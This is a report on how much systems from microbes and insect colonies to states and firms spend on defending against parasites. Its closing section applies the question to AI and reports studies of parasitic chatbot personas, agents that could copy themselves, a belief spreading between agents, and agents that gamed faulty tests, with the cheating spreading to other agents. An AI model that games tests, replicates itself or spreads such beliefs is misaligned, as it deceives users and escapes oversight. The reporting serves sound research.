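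Snakes may not have caused all of the differences among newts. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) reports that newt toxicity and snake resistance roughly match where the species live together. But toxicity also closely follows how the newt populations are related, so some populations may be highly poisonous because they inherited the trait from a common ancestor. We also can't calculate a defense share from the amount of poison without knowing how many offspring the newts lose by making it.

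The cases above differ in what they do to the defense share:

| Outcome | Example | Likely effect on the defense share |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | *Pseudomonas* and its phage at first | Rises, unless defense becomes cheaper or resources grow |
| Cycling | Bacteria and phages in soil | Level if new defenses replace old ones, but can swing |
| Stalemate | Bacteria and phages with a continuous food supply | Constant |
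| Escape by the host | *E. coli* with a changed surface molecule | Falls to the upkeep of one defense |
| Escape by the attacker | Garter snakes that newts cannot poison | Falls in time, because the old defense no longer pays |

If we measure only the share, we can't tell the last two rows apart, as in the worked model. Escape also may not last, since a different parasite can arrive or the old one can find another way in. The table is not complete. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, another review from 2025, lists several other patterns that biologists have studied less.

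### Parasites that arise from their own hosts

Even a host that has escaped all its parasites may produce new ones. The thought experiment by Koonin and colleagues, in which a self-copying molecule loses its instructions but keeps its tag, resembles test-tube experiments that Sol Spiegelman and others began in the 1960s. They mixed the RNA of a virus called Qβ with the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube. Because the researchers supplied the enzyme, the RNA no longer needed the instructions for making it, and after 74 transfers it had lost 83% of its length. Further experiments produced even shorter molecules that were little more than the tag. Viroids, tiny RNAs that cause disease in plants, are similarly copied by enzymes they carry no instructions for.

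In later experiments, the RNA had to provide its own enzyme. Norikazu Ichihashi's laboratory in Japan put RNA carrying the enzyme's gene into water droplets in oil, together with everything needed to make proteins. Parasites soon appeared, which were shorter RNAs that lacked the gene and used the enzyme made by the others. The droplets limited the damage because a parasite alone in a droplet has no enzyme to copy it. In results published in 2022, three kinds of host and two kinds of parasite remained after 240 rounds of copying. Their numbers fluctuated at first but gradually became steadier.

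Parasites also appeared in Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, and let the copies mutate and compete for space and processor time. Soon there were programs of only 45 instructions that had lost the copying routine and ran their neighbors' instead. Some hosts then evolved so that these parasites could not use them. Later programs used the parasites' processor time to make copies of their own code, which drove the parasites extinct. The descendants of these later programs came to rely on one another for copying, and a new kind of cheat, 27 instructions long, exploited that reliance.

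Tierra let any program run its neighbors' instructions. Without that rule, a program that lost its copying routine would have left no copies. The RNA experiments also depend on an enzyme that will copy any molecule with the right tag. These results therefore support the idea that parasites arise wherever copies compete and can use one another's machinery, but they do not show that every possible system has to share its machinery.

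### Can parasites be eliminated for good?

Koonin and colleagues argue that parasites are bound to persist as well as to appear, and a small mathematical model in their paper shows what keeping them out would require. In it, a parasite copies itself q times as fast as the host because it is shorter. A defense of strength e divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + e, but also divides the host's by 1 + αe, where α measures how costly the defense is. If host and parasite decay at the same rate, the parasite cannot invade as long as

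(1 + e) / (1 + αe) > q

However strong the defense is, the left side stays below 1 / α, so a parasite faster than that always gets in. Against slower ones, setting the two sides equal gives the smallest share of its copying rate that the host has to give up:

defense share = α × (q − 1) / (1 − α)

If α is 0.01, the share is 9% against a parasite that copies 10 times as fast as the host and 49% against one that copies 50 times as fast. At 100 times, the share would be the entire budget, but a real population would collapse at a lower speed than that, once the hosts copied too slowly to replace their losses.

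Yet this parasite can't become shorter than the tag. Koonin and colleagues do not use that limit to calculate a ceiling on how much of its copying rate the host must give up for defense. The genome of Qβ is about 4,200 letters long, and one of the shortest RNAs from Spiegelman's laboratory has about 220, so the shorter RNA could copy about 19 times as fast. With the same α, keeping it out would take about 18% of the host's copying rate, and shortening it further could not raise that share by much. The ceiling applies only to parasites whose advantage is their length. A parasite that evolves to evade the defense makes it less effective without reducing what the host gives up for it, and the model does not include this.

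Once a defense has driven out the parasites, hosts without it start to take over, at a speed that depends on how much the defense slows growth. If losing the defense raises growth by 10% per generation and one host in a million has lost it, they will outnumber the rest after about 145 generations. With a 1% advantage, it takes about 1,400. If a defense slows growth only slightly, a population could therefore keep it for a long time between attacks, and Koonin and colleagues accept that regular invasions can preserve such a defense.

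The argument depends on the assumption that unused defenses disappear. Koonin and colleagues cite an analysis of microbial genomes in which defense genes reduced fitness on average, about as much as transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves within a genome. McGonigle, Leitão and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity*, also found that one of their three wasp-resistant fly species soon lost its resistance. But that resistance harmed the flies only when food was short, so selection against an unused defense may be weak in good conditions.

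Some results seem to contradict the assumption. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* found that most water fleas that fought off an infection did about as well as those never exposed to it. But this is a response cost, and the standing cost is what matters after the parasites are gone. Even a defense with no standing cost can disappear if nothing selects for it, because mutations back to the susceptible form can steadily remove resistance, as Koskella (2018) points out in *Resistance gained, resistance lost*. The argument therefore needs only a weaker assumption than the one Koonin and colleagues make, though a defense that decays through mutation alone may last much longer than one that selection removes.

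Erik van Nimwegen, a reviewer of the paper, accepted the evolutionary argument but considered the thermodynamic minimum irrelevant to it, because living things use energy in everything they do. He noted that *E. coli* makes only about one copying error per thousand divisions, which suggests that accuracy doesn't take much energy. Koonin and colleagues replied that billions of years of evolution had optimized the bacterium's repair systems. Van Nimwegen seems right that the argument works without the thermodynamic minimum, so researchers have to measure how much defense a host can sustain.

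Van Nimwegen suggested another loophole. Perfectly defended hosts might coexist with mutants whose defense has failed. Parasites would live only on the mutants, and their continued presence would preserve the defense in the other hosts. Koonin and colleagues saw no evidence that such a system is plausible, but the bacteria and phages in a stalemate look rather similar. If so, parasites always persist in the population, though most hosts carry none.

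In some models parasites do disappear completely. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulated simple cells containing genes that need one another, and replaced a quarter of the genes with parasites that copied 50% faster. The parasites were practically gone after about 16 generations. When a cell divided, some daughters received fewer parasites than others by chance, and those daughters grew faster. Parasites and useful genes did not coexist under any setting the researchers tried. However, they added parasites only once, at the start. If copying errors kept creating new ones, as in the RNA experiments, a few would always be present.

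Outcomes are harsher in the simplest models, which have no separate cells. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up coauthored by Koonin, found that an inefficient parasite dies out, while an efficient one destroys its hosts and then itself. The parasite and host can coexist stably only if they differ by more than a small mutation. So even in this group's models, a particular parasite may not persist, and the argument that parasites are inevitable rests mostly on new ones appearing.

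Real parasites also sometimes go extinct in experiments. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, grew *Pseudomonas* and its phage with much or little food, in mixed or still flasks. The phages died out more often in mixed flasks and when food was scarce. With little food, highly resistant bacteria also made phage extinction more likely. But no new phages could enter the flasks. To stay free of parasites outside the laboratory, a population would also have to keep out those of its neighbors.

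People have eliminated at least one of their own parasites, smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Countries stopped routine vaccination, as the argument implies they would once the defense no longer brought a benefit. Immunity to related viruses declined too, which probably helped mpox to spread. Governments still keep vaccine stocks and laboratories that can identify smallpox, which takes far fewer resources than vaccinating everyone. Natural selection could not have kept such a reserve, because it does not preserve a defense for an attack that may come decades later.

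## Comparing with many-celled bodies, insect colonies, states and firms

If larger or richer systems had to spend a growing share of their budget on defense, growth would eventually leave nothing for other uses. The models so far cannot establish whether the share grows, because most assume hosts of a fixed size and parasites that adapt by trial and error. Animals, insect colonies and states vary enormously in size, and states and firms also face attackers who can plan.

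### Cancer in large and small bodies

Cancer is a parasite that arises from the host's own cells. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, describes cancer cells as exploiting the communal structure of the body for resources to multiply. Since any cell might start doing this, a body with more cells should get more cancer. If each of C cells has a chance p of becoming malignant in a given time, the chance that at least one does is

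1 − (1 − p)^C

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates with a one-in-a-million chance, p, that any given cell becomes cancerous. An animal with 10,000 cells would then have a 1% chance of cancer, and one with three million cells, far fewer than a person's tens of trillions, would have a 95% chance.

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. This became known as Peto's paradox. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and rejected the paradox because larger species got more cancer. Simons replied that the increase is far too small to resolve the paradox. Cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% while body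 mass grows roughly 3,000-fold, so each doubling of mass raises the cancer rate by only about 9%. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection. Both replies seem right about what Peto meant, and Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that large birds and mammals have evolved better control of cell growth. The data are rough, though. Published estimates of the share of Asian elephants that develop malignant tumors range from 0.4% to 14.6%.

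How much better do the defenses of a large animal have to be? A model in Boddy, Kokko and colleagues (2015), *Cancer susceptibility and reproductive trade-offs*, helps to answer this. In it, a line of cells becomes cancerous after n separate steps, each of which happens at a rate k. A defense of strength d slows every step to (1 − d) × k. As long as cancer is rare, the chance that one of N cell lines has completed all the steps by age t is roughly

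N × ((1 − d) × k × t)ⁿ

The rates of the steps multiply, so slowing each step a little reduces the total risk a lot. With three steps, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells has the same total risk if each step is ten times slower. If it also lives 30 times as long, each step must be another 30 times slower.

Measurements suggest where the factor of 30 comes from. *From mice to humans* describes a study of 16 mammal species by Cagan and colleagues, in which cells of long-lived species accumulated far fewer mutations per year, so the total at death was similar across species. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that mutations vary threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold. The remaining factor of ten must come from something else, such as elephants' roughly 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes cells with damaged DNA kill themselves. Within a species, where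 defenses differ much less, large dogs and tall people do get more cancer than small ones.

The cost of all this is much less certain. Boddy and colleagues assume that defense makes an animal less competitive in reproduction:

competitiveness = 1 − d^β

A defense that halves the speed of each step (d = 0.5) then halves competitiveness if β is 1, but reduces it by only 3% if β is 5. Fitness is competitiveness raised to a power α, multiplied by the expected length of life without cancer. With a higher α, more of the offspring go to the strongest competitors. In nearly all the cases Boddy and colleagues calculated, the best level of defense falls as α rises. It also falls when predators or other dangers kill most animals before cancer could. Competition within a species can therefore reduce the share of resources that goes to defense, but the resources freed go into winning mates rather than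 into a surplus.

Some evidence supports the assumed trade-off. Genes that suppress tumors, such as BRCA, also affect fertility, and domestic hens, which lay eggs almost continuously, seem especially prone to cancer. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* states that cancer defenses use energy and compete with other vital functions, but none of these papers gives the share of any budget that goes to defense. Large animals may also get some of their protection without spending anything on it. In one variant of the model that Erten, Tollis and Kokko present in *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (2025), the steps toward cancer slow down in larger bodies because each gram of tissue uses less energy. With their exponent, a thousandfold increase in mass slows each step about eightfold.

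That model was built mainly to follow a lineage whose body size shrinks, as happened in the dinosaurs that became birds. An animal of 0.8 kg does not need the cancer defenses of a 220 kg ancestor. In the simulations, the unneeded defenses decay if they reduce reproduction and if mutations that weaken them are common enough. If such mutations are rare, the descendants keep more protection than they need and have fewer offspring as a result. So a defense share can also reflect threats that disappeared long ago.

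Cancer therefore shows that a body can grow enormously without a matching rise in its losses to parasites. Biologists have measured these losses in many species but not the spending on defense, so the evidence does not show that the share spent on defense stays level.

### Soldiers in insect colonies

In insect colonies, some of the spending is visible because certain individuals do little except defend. The stingless bee *Tetragonisca angustula* (jataí in Brazil) has guards that stand at the nest entrance or hover in front of it. Grüter, Menezes and colleagues report in *A morphologically specialized soldier caste improves colony defense* that the guards weigh about 30% more than foragers. Only 1 to 2% of emerging workers are this size, which is about 1.3 to 2.6% by weight. A colony of 10,000 has 20 to 40 guards on duty at any time, or 0.2 to 0.4% of its members.

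The share is small even though the bees' main enemy, the robber bee *Lestrimelitta limao*, lives by plundering other nests and often destroys the colony. A robber weighs about three times as much as a jataí worker. When Grüter and colleagues staged 80 fights between single guards and single robbers, the robbers won every one, but they took longer to defeat larger guards. A guard that clamped its jaws onto a wing or antenna usually stayed attached even after it died, and the robber could no longer fly. Such a guard may stop a scout from starting a raid, or give the colony time to send out more defenders.

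Colonies adjust the number of soldiers to the threat. Segers, von Zuben and Grüter (2016), in *Local differences in parasitism and competition shape defensive investment*, found 43% more soldiers at the entrance where robber bees were present. With that increase, a colony with 40 guards would have 57, still well under 1% of its workers. Putting the scent of robbers at the entrance also raised the number of soldiers. It stayed high for two to three worker lifespans after the experiment, or about 40 to 60 days, by which time most of the workers that had met the scent were probably dead.

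Over longer periods, robbers may have changed the bees themselves. In *Repeated evolution of soldier sub-castes suggests parasitism drives social complexity*, Grüter, Segers and colleagues (2017) compared 28 species of stingless bee. Guards were larger than food collectors in seven of the ten species that robbers are known to attack, but in only three of the other 18. Species with larger colonies did not have a more varied workforce.

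Other colonies have more soldiers. Grüter, Menezes and colleagues put the share at 1 to 2% for one termite and usually more than 3% for ants that have soldiers. Some flatworms have far more. These worms are parasites themselves, and their colonies live inside snails, where they have to fight off other flatworms. In *Social trematode parasites increase standing army size*, Resetarits, Torchin and Hechinger (2020) counted soldiers and reproductive worms in 168 colonies of six species. One species had more soldiers than reproductive worms, while another had only about one soldier for every ten. Soldiers are much smaller, so they make up a smaller share by weight. The number of soldiers per reproductive worm roughly doubled from the safest sites to the most dangerous, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3.1 times. If a colony starts with one soldier for every four reproductive worms, a doubling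 raises the soldiers' share of the colony from 20% to 33%.

Counting soldiers can miss most of a colony's defense. Honeybees have no soldiers, but every worker has a sting. Ants have armor, a hard outer layer called the cuticle, which Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) studied in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some ants sacrifice stronger exoskeletons for larger colonies*, the researchers scanned ants of more than 500 species and found that cuticle made up about 6 to 35% of the body's volume. Even the lowest figure is larger than the usual share of soldiers, though the cuticle also supports the ant's muscles and keeps it from drying out.

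Ant species with larger colonies tended to have thinner cuticle. Matte and colleagues propose that workers in large colonies need less armor because the colony protects them collectively, by defending the nest and controlling disease. *Ant societies rose by trading individual protection for collective power*, published by OIST, the Okinawa institute where some of them work, adds that thinner armor may also have made larger colonies possible. The finding is a correlation between species, and the researchers did not measure total spending on defense. Still, it is the best sign in these comparisons that the share of resources spent on defense can fall as a system grows.

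Geometry may be part of the reason. A bee colony twice as large may still have just one entrance, and doubling a country's area lengthens its border by only about 40% if its shape stays the same. But doubling a body's size doubles the number of cells that might become cancerous. Growth should therefore raise the defense share less when attackers must enter from outside than when any part of the system can turn against it.

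### What states and firms spend

The most widely used figures on military spending come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which puts the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of output. Spending rose by 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but its share of output rose only from 2.2% to 2.5% because the world economy also grew. The clearest example is China, where spending rose by 62% over the same period but stayed at about 1.7% of output.

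Wealth does not predict well what share of its output a state spends on its military. The United States spends 3.1% and Switzerland 0.8%, while Pakistan spends 2.9% and Mexico 0.7%. Enemies seem to matter more. Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine, went from 1.9% in 2016 to 4.5% in 2025. Ukraine went from 3.7% to an estimated 40%, which excludes military aid because SIPRI counts that as spending by the donor. Russia, which attacked it, spends 7.5% of a much larger economy. Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998) estimates that military spending took about 40% of output in the United States at its peak and more than half in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union. States can therefore spend far more than their peacetime shares of 2 or 3%.

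Firms usually measure their spending on computer security as a share of their total spending on information technology (IT). The 2025 *Security Budget Benchmark Report* by IANS Research and Artico Search, based on a survey of security chiefs, puts the average at about 11%. In the previous year's survey, security spending averaged about 0.7% of revenue. In 2016 the research firm Gartner reported that the share of IT budgets ranged from about 1 to 13% across firms, and warned that it is a poor measure of how well protected a firm is. A firm with old, badly maintained systems may need to spend more than one whose systems were secure from the start.

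The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use a much wider category, which they call guard labor. The narrow version covers soldiers, police, private guards, court and prison staff, civilian employees of the military and workers who make weapons. In 2014 they estimated that this group numbered 5.2 million people in the United States in 2011, or about 3.4% of the labor force. Their 2006 paper *Guard Labor* also counts workplace supervisors, because part of their job is to make sure that employees do what they are paid for. The widest version, which comes to about a quarter of the labor force, includes prisoners and the unemployed, on the argument that the threat of losing one's job or freedom makes others obey.

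The narrow version probably leaves out a good deal of defense, such as the time accountants spend preventing fraud. The widest one includes much that is not defense against parasites, since supervisors also train people and coordinate their work, and most of the unemployed are out of work for reasons unrelated to discipline. Bowles and Jayadev also found more guard labor in countries with more unequal incomes. A correlation between countries cannot establish that inequality is the cause, but if it is, a society could lower its defense share by giving fewer people a reason to take from others.

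| What is counted | Figure | Budget it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| World military spending, 2025 | 2.5% | Output |
| World military spending, 2025 | 6.9% | Government spending, average across countries |
| Russian military spending, 2025 | 7.5% | Output |
| Russian military spending, 2025 | 20% | Government spending |
| Ukrainian military spending, 2025 | 40% | Output |
| Computer security in surveyed firms, 2025 | About 11% | IT budget |
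| Computer security in surveyed firms, 2024 | About 0.7% | Revenue |
| Guard labor in the United States, narrow version, 2011 | About 3.4% | Labor force |
| Guard labor in the United States, widest version, early 2000s | About a quarter | Labor force |

Adding 2.5%, 11% and 25% would not give a meaningful total, because each figure is a share of a different budget. Converting them all to shares of output would help only partly. Revenue, for example, counts the same goods several times as they pass from one firm to the next. The categories also overlap. Soldiers count as guard labor, and their pay counts as military spending. A security analyst at an arms manufacturer could appear in all three categories. The figures also omit other defenses, such as door locks and the time people spend entering passwords.

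Military spending pays for attack as well as defense, so not all of Russia's 7.5% is a defense share in this report's sense. Even a state that only wants to defend itself usually buys weapons that could also be used to invade its neighbors, and the neighbors respond by buying more of their own. To see where this leads, we need a model in which each side chooses its spending in anticipation of the other's.

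### A contest between two planners

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V. One spends x and the other spends y, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power m. The first side's expected gain is

V × xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ) − x

The economist Gordon Tullock made this kind of contest well known in 1980. The exponent m measures how decisive a difference in spending is. At the best level of spending, one more unit raises the expected winnings by exactly one unit:

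m × V × xᵐ⁻¹ × yᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)² = 1

Both sides face the same problem, so they end up spending the same amount. With y = x, the left side becomes m × V / (4x), and therefore

x = mV / 4

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning for a side that spends twice as much | Spending by each side | Spending by both | Expected gain of each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5% of V | 25% of V | 37.5% of V |
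| 1 | 67% | 25% of V | 50% of V | 25% of V |
| 2 | 80% | 50% of V | 100% of V | 0 |

The formula stops applying when m is greater than 2. Each side would then spend more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spent nothing, the other could win by spending almost nothing, and the first side would then gain by competing again. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, so the sides have to vary their spending unpredictably. Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed in 1994 that, on average, the two sides together still spend as much as the prize is worth, half each.

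In this model, the value of the prize limits spending, because no planner will knowingly spend more on a contest than winning can bring in. If both sides become ten times as good at fighting, their chances stay the same and so does their spending. If the prize doubles, spending doubles. A country whose wealth doubles, with the same fraction of it at stake, would therefore keep the same defense share, as China has done.

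An advantage for either side lowers the spending of both. If m is 1 and each unit the attacker spends is worth four of the defender's, each side spends 16% of V instead of 25%. The defender now loses the prize 80% of the time, so its total burden rises from 75% to 96% of V. As in the earlier models, a lower share spent on defense can mean that the defense is failing.

The outcome also changes if the prize is worth less to the attacker. A thief may be able to sell a painting for only a tenth of its value. If m is 1, the owner then spends 8% of the painting's value and loses it 9% of the time, for a total burden of about 17%. Measures that make stolen things hard to use or sell can therefore save more than stronger locks.

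All these are shares of the prize, not of the budget, and the same distinction matters for the 37% rule in computer security. A state that spends 2.5% of its output on its military could be in a contest over 10% of its output with m equal to 1, or over 5% with m equal to 2. We cannot tell which from its spending alone. If Ukraine's entire output is at stake, spending 40% of it corresponds to an m of 1.6. This is only an illustration, since the two sides are unequal and more than a year's output depends on the result.

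### How a balance breaks down

In Tullock's contest, the sides fight with resources from outside the contest. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied sides that fight over the resources they live on, as tribes do over land or animals over territory. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how much it will hold. Hirshleifer calls this anarchy because there is no authority above the contestants, but it can be orderly, with each side keeping its territory for a long time.

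If both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, the ratio between their resources after each round is the previous ratio raised to the power m. Suppose one side starts with 20% more than the other. If m is 0.5, its lead shrinks to about 10% after one round and 5% after two. If m is 2, its lead grows to 44% and then 107%, and it soon has nearly everything. The balance is stable only if m is below 1. This condition is stricter than in Tullock's contest because here the resources won in one round can be used in the next.

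The same assumptions give a defense share. For two equal sides and the simplest form of production, the fraction of resources that each puts into fighting is

m / (2 − m)

This share is 33% for an m of 0.5, 50% for an m of two thirds and 82% for an m of 0.9. As m approaches 1, the share approaches the entire budget. So this model has no ceiling that reserves a fixed amount for other uses, unless something keeps m low. Mountains, fortifications or poor communications might keep it low by making it hard for the stronger side to exploit its advantage.

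The balance can also fail at a low m. Each side needs a minimum income to survive, and fighting may leave it with less. If each side holds 50 units and m is two thirds, each puts 25 into fighting and lives on the other 25, so both would fail if they needed 30. Hirshleifer argues that anarchy can then break down into disorder or be replaced by a hierarchy. A ruler who prevents fighting could greatly reduce the share that goes to defense, but might take the savings.

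In both models, m is fixed, and attack and defense work in the same way. In reality, the advantage may depend on how much the two sides invest.

### When more investment on both sides helps the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) finds that, in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, increasing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

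When one state tries to invade another across a long border, the outcome depends on the size of both armies. If neither side has an army, the defender keeps its land. If both have small armies, the attacker can concentrate its troops and go through one of the many gaps in the defender's line. Once the armies are large enough for the defender to cover the entire border, further growth on both sides makes a breakthrough harder.

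Software works similarly. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, while defenders look for flaws to repair. An attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose, to simplify the argument, that a program has 20 flaws and that each side finds any given flaw with the same probability q, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker gets in is

1 − (1 − q × (1 − q))²⁰

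| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

As both sides' tools improve, the attacker's chances rise until each side finds half of the flaws, then fall. But the defender must find nearly all of them to be reasonably safe, because the attacker's chances are as good when each side finds 95% as when each finds 5%.

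The result depends on the supply of flaws being limited. If every update adds new ones, the defender has to start searching again each time and may never get past the dangerous middle of the table. A repair also protects nobody until owners install it, so if many of them wait for months, attackers can use flaws that the developers have already found. The same caution applies on land, where a line fully covered against infantry may be open to aircraft.

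Garfinkel and Dafoe describe who wins at a given level of investment, not what share of a budget that investment takes. A defender might become safe only by spending more than it has. But if a border has a fixed length, or a program has a fixed number of flaws, the amount needed to reach a given level of safety is also fixed, and it becomes a smaller share of the defender's resources as they grow.

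### Where the share seems to have a ceiling

The case for a ceiling on defense spending is strongest for systems with few ways in and only part of their wealth at risk, such as bee colonies and most states at peace. Even when bees respond strongly to robbers, soldiers remain a percent or two of the workforce. In the contest model, the share a state spends on defense need not rise with its wealth. Intelligent attackers do not change this by themselves, since in that model planning stops both sides from spending more than the prize is worth.

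Evidence from wars for survival suggests that there is no useful upper limit on the share spent on defense. States have put half their output into such wars, and Hirshleifer's model allows a share close to 100% when small advantages are decisive. It is still unclear whether there is a useful limit for cancer defense or computer security. Large animals lose little to cancer, but how much of their resources they use to prevent it is unknown. Firms report what they spend on computer security, but the surveys cover too few years and measure protection too poorly to show whether the share is leveling off.

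The comparisons may also understate how much defense a system needs, because they include only systems that still exist. Robbers have destroyed some bee colonies, and stronger neighbors have absorbed many states. Some of these may have needed to devote a larger share of their resources to defense than they could spare.

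## Applying the estimate to AI systems

The estimate is harder to apply to AI systems than to colonies or states, because both the systems and their attackers change within months. An AI ecosystem consists of AI models, the agents that run on them (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), the computers they use and the people they work for. Parasites can take computing time, money, and users' attention and trust from it.

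### What lives off an AI ecosystem

Ordinary malware clearly qualifies as a parasite, and it is hard to get rid of. According to the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), police in eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021 to stop the malware Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

Chatbot personas are a more doubtful case. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes searching hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Many belonged to people whose chatbot had taken on a mystical character, usually in ChatGPT 4o and from early 2025. These users published the persona's manifestos and texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez found many cases harmless but considers most cases parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs.

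Such users count as hosts to a parasite if helping the AI leaves them worse off, whatever their motives. One commenter objected that they may be misguided altruists who believe they are helping a sentient being, but a bird that feeds a young cuckoo also does so willingly. A search for striking accounts cannot show how many users are worse off.

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes a possible next step, an agent that copies itself without human help. The text files that make such an agent distinctive total about 50 kilobytes, far less than a model. Like the shortened RNAs in test-tube experiments, the agent would lack the machinery that runs it, so it would need other people's servers and models. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could therefore help stop it. The essay is a forecast and reports no outbreak. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory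 test and concludes that personas could now copy themselves with much less human help than in 2025.

Ideas can also spread directly between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared coding project and told one of them to spread a belief. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on three of the models tested, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some agents abandoned their work. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. If the warning is 100 words long and the agent reads 50,000 words during a task, this defense adds 0.2% to its reading.

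### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best measurements are of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Such agents resemble cells that stop doing their job in the body, since the user pays for working code and gets code that only appears to work.

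| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| After a warning, with the cheat not marked as accepted | 20% |
| After the same warning, with the cheat marked as accepted | 82% |
| In networks of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbor | 44% |
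| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |

Detecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet of the agents that then saw those cheats, a third cheated too. A reviewer also uses computing time on every submission, while a warning from an honest teammate uses very little. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But to work, the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat.

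Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be a defense that uses few resources, though it also discards anything useful the old agent had learned.

The experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how common it is. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The comparison between neighbors is also weaker than the others, because a problem that tempts many agents would make both an agent and its neighbors more likely to cheat. The tests with planted cheats avoid this difficulty.

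### Exposure and effectiveness

AI probably increases exposure, the fraction of output that a system would lose without defense. As agents do more of a firm's work, an intruder who controls them can take or spoil more of its output. Nobody has measured exposure directly, because hardly anyone runs a valuable system with no security.

AI could move effectiveness in either direction. Suppose defense becomes c times cheaper, but attackers improve so much that halving the losses takes a times as much defense. Then

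new k = old k × c / a

Progress in defense helps only if it outpaces progress in attack. If the same defense comes to take a tenth of the resources, but attackers' progress makes five times as much defense necessary, effectiveness doubles. In the worked model, with an exposure of 1, raising effectiveness from 20 to 40 lowers the best defense share from 14% to 9%.

### Proofs, shared fixes and filters

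Formal verification is the strongest candidate for greatly reducing the resources that defense requires. It involves writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, then having another program check each step of the proof. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines.

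In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, another company. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The work took a few weeks.

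This does not mean that proof has become 900 times cheaper, because a few weeks is calendar time and leaves out the price of the computing. The new proofs also establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the program does what its specification requires. They show only that programs built from the libraries do not crash or misuse memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees are limited to 239 ways of feeding data into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports a proof covering the complete run of a program on the more widely used x86 chips.

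Formal proof suits AI because mistakes in a proof do little harm. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Errors in the proof therefore use up computing time without weakening the guarantee. But the checker cannot detect that a specification differs from what the owner wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) also warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

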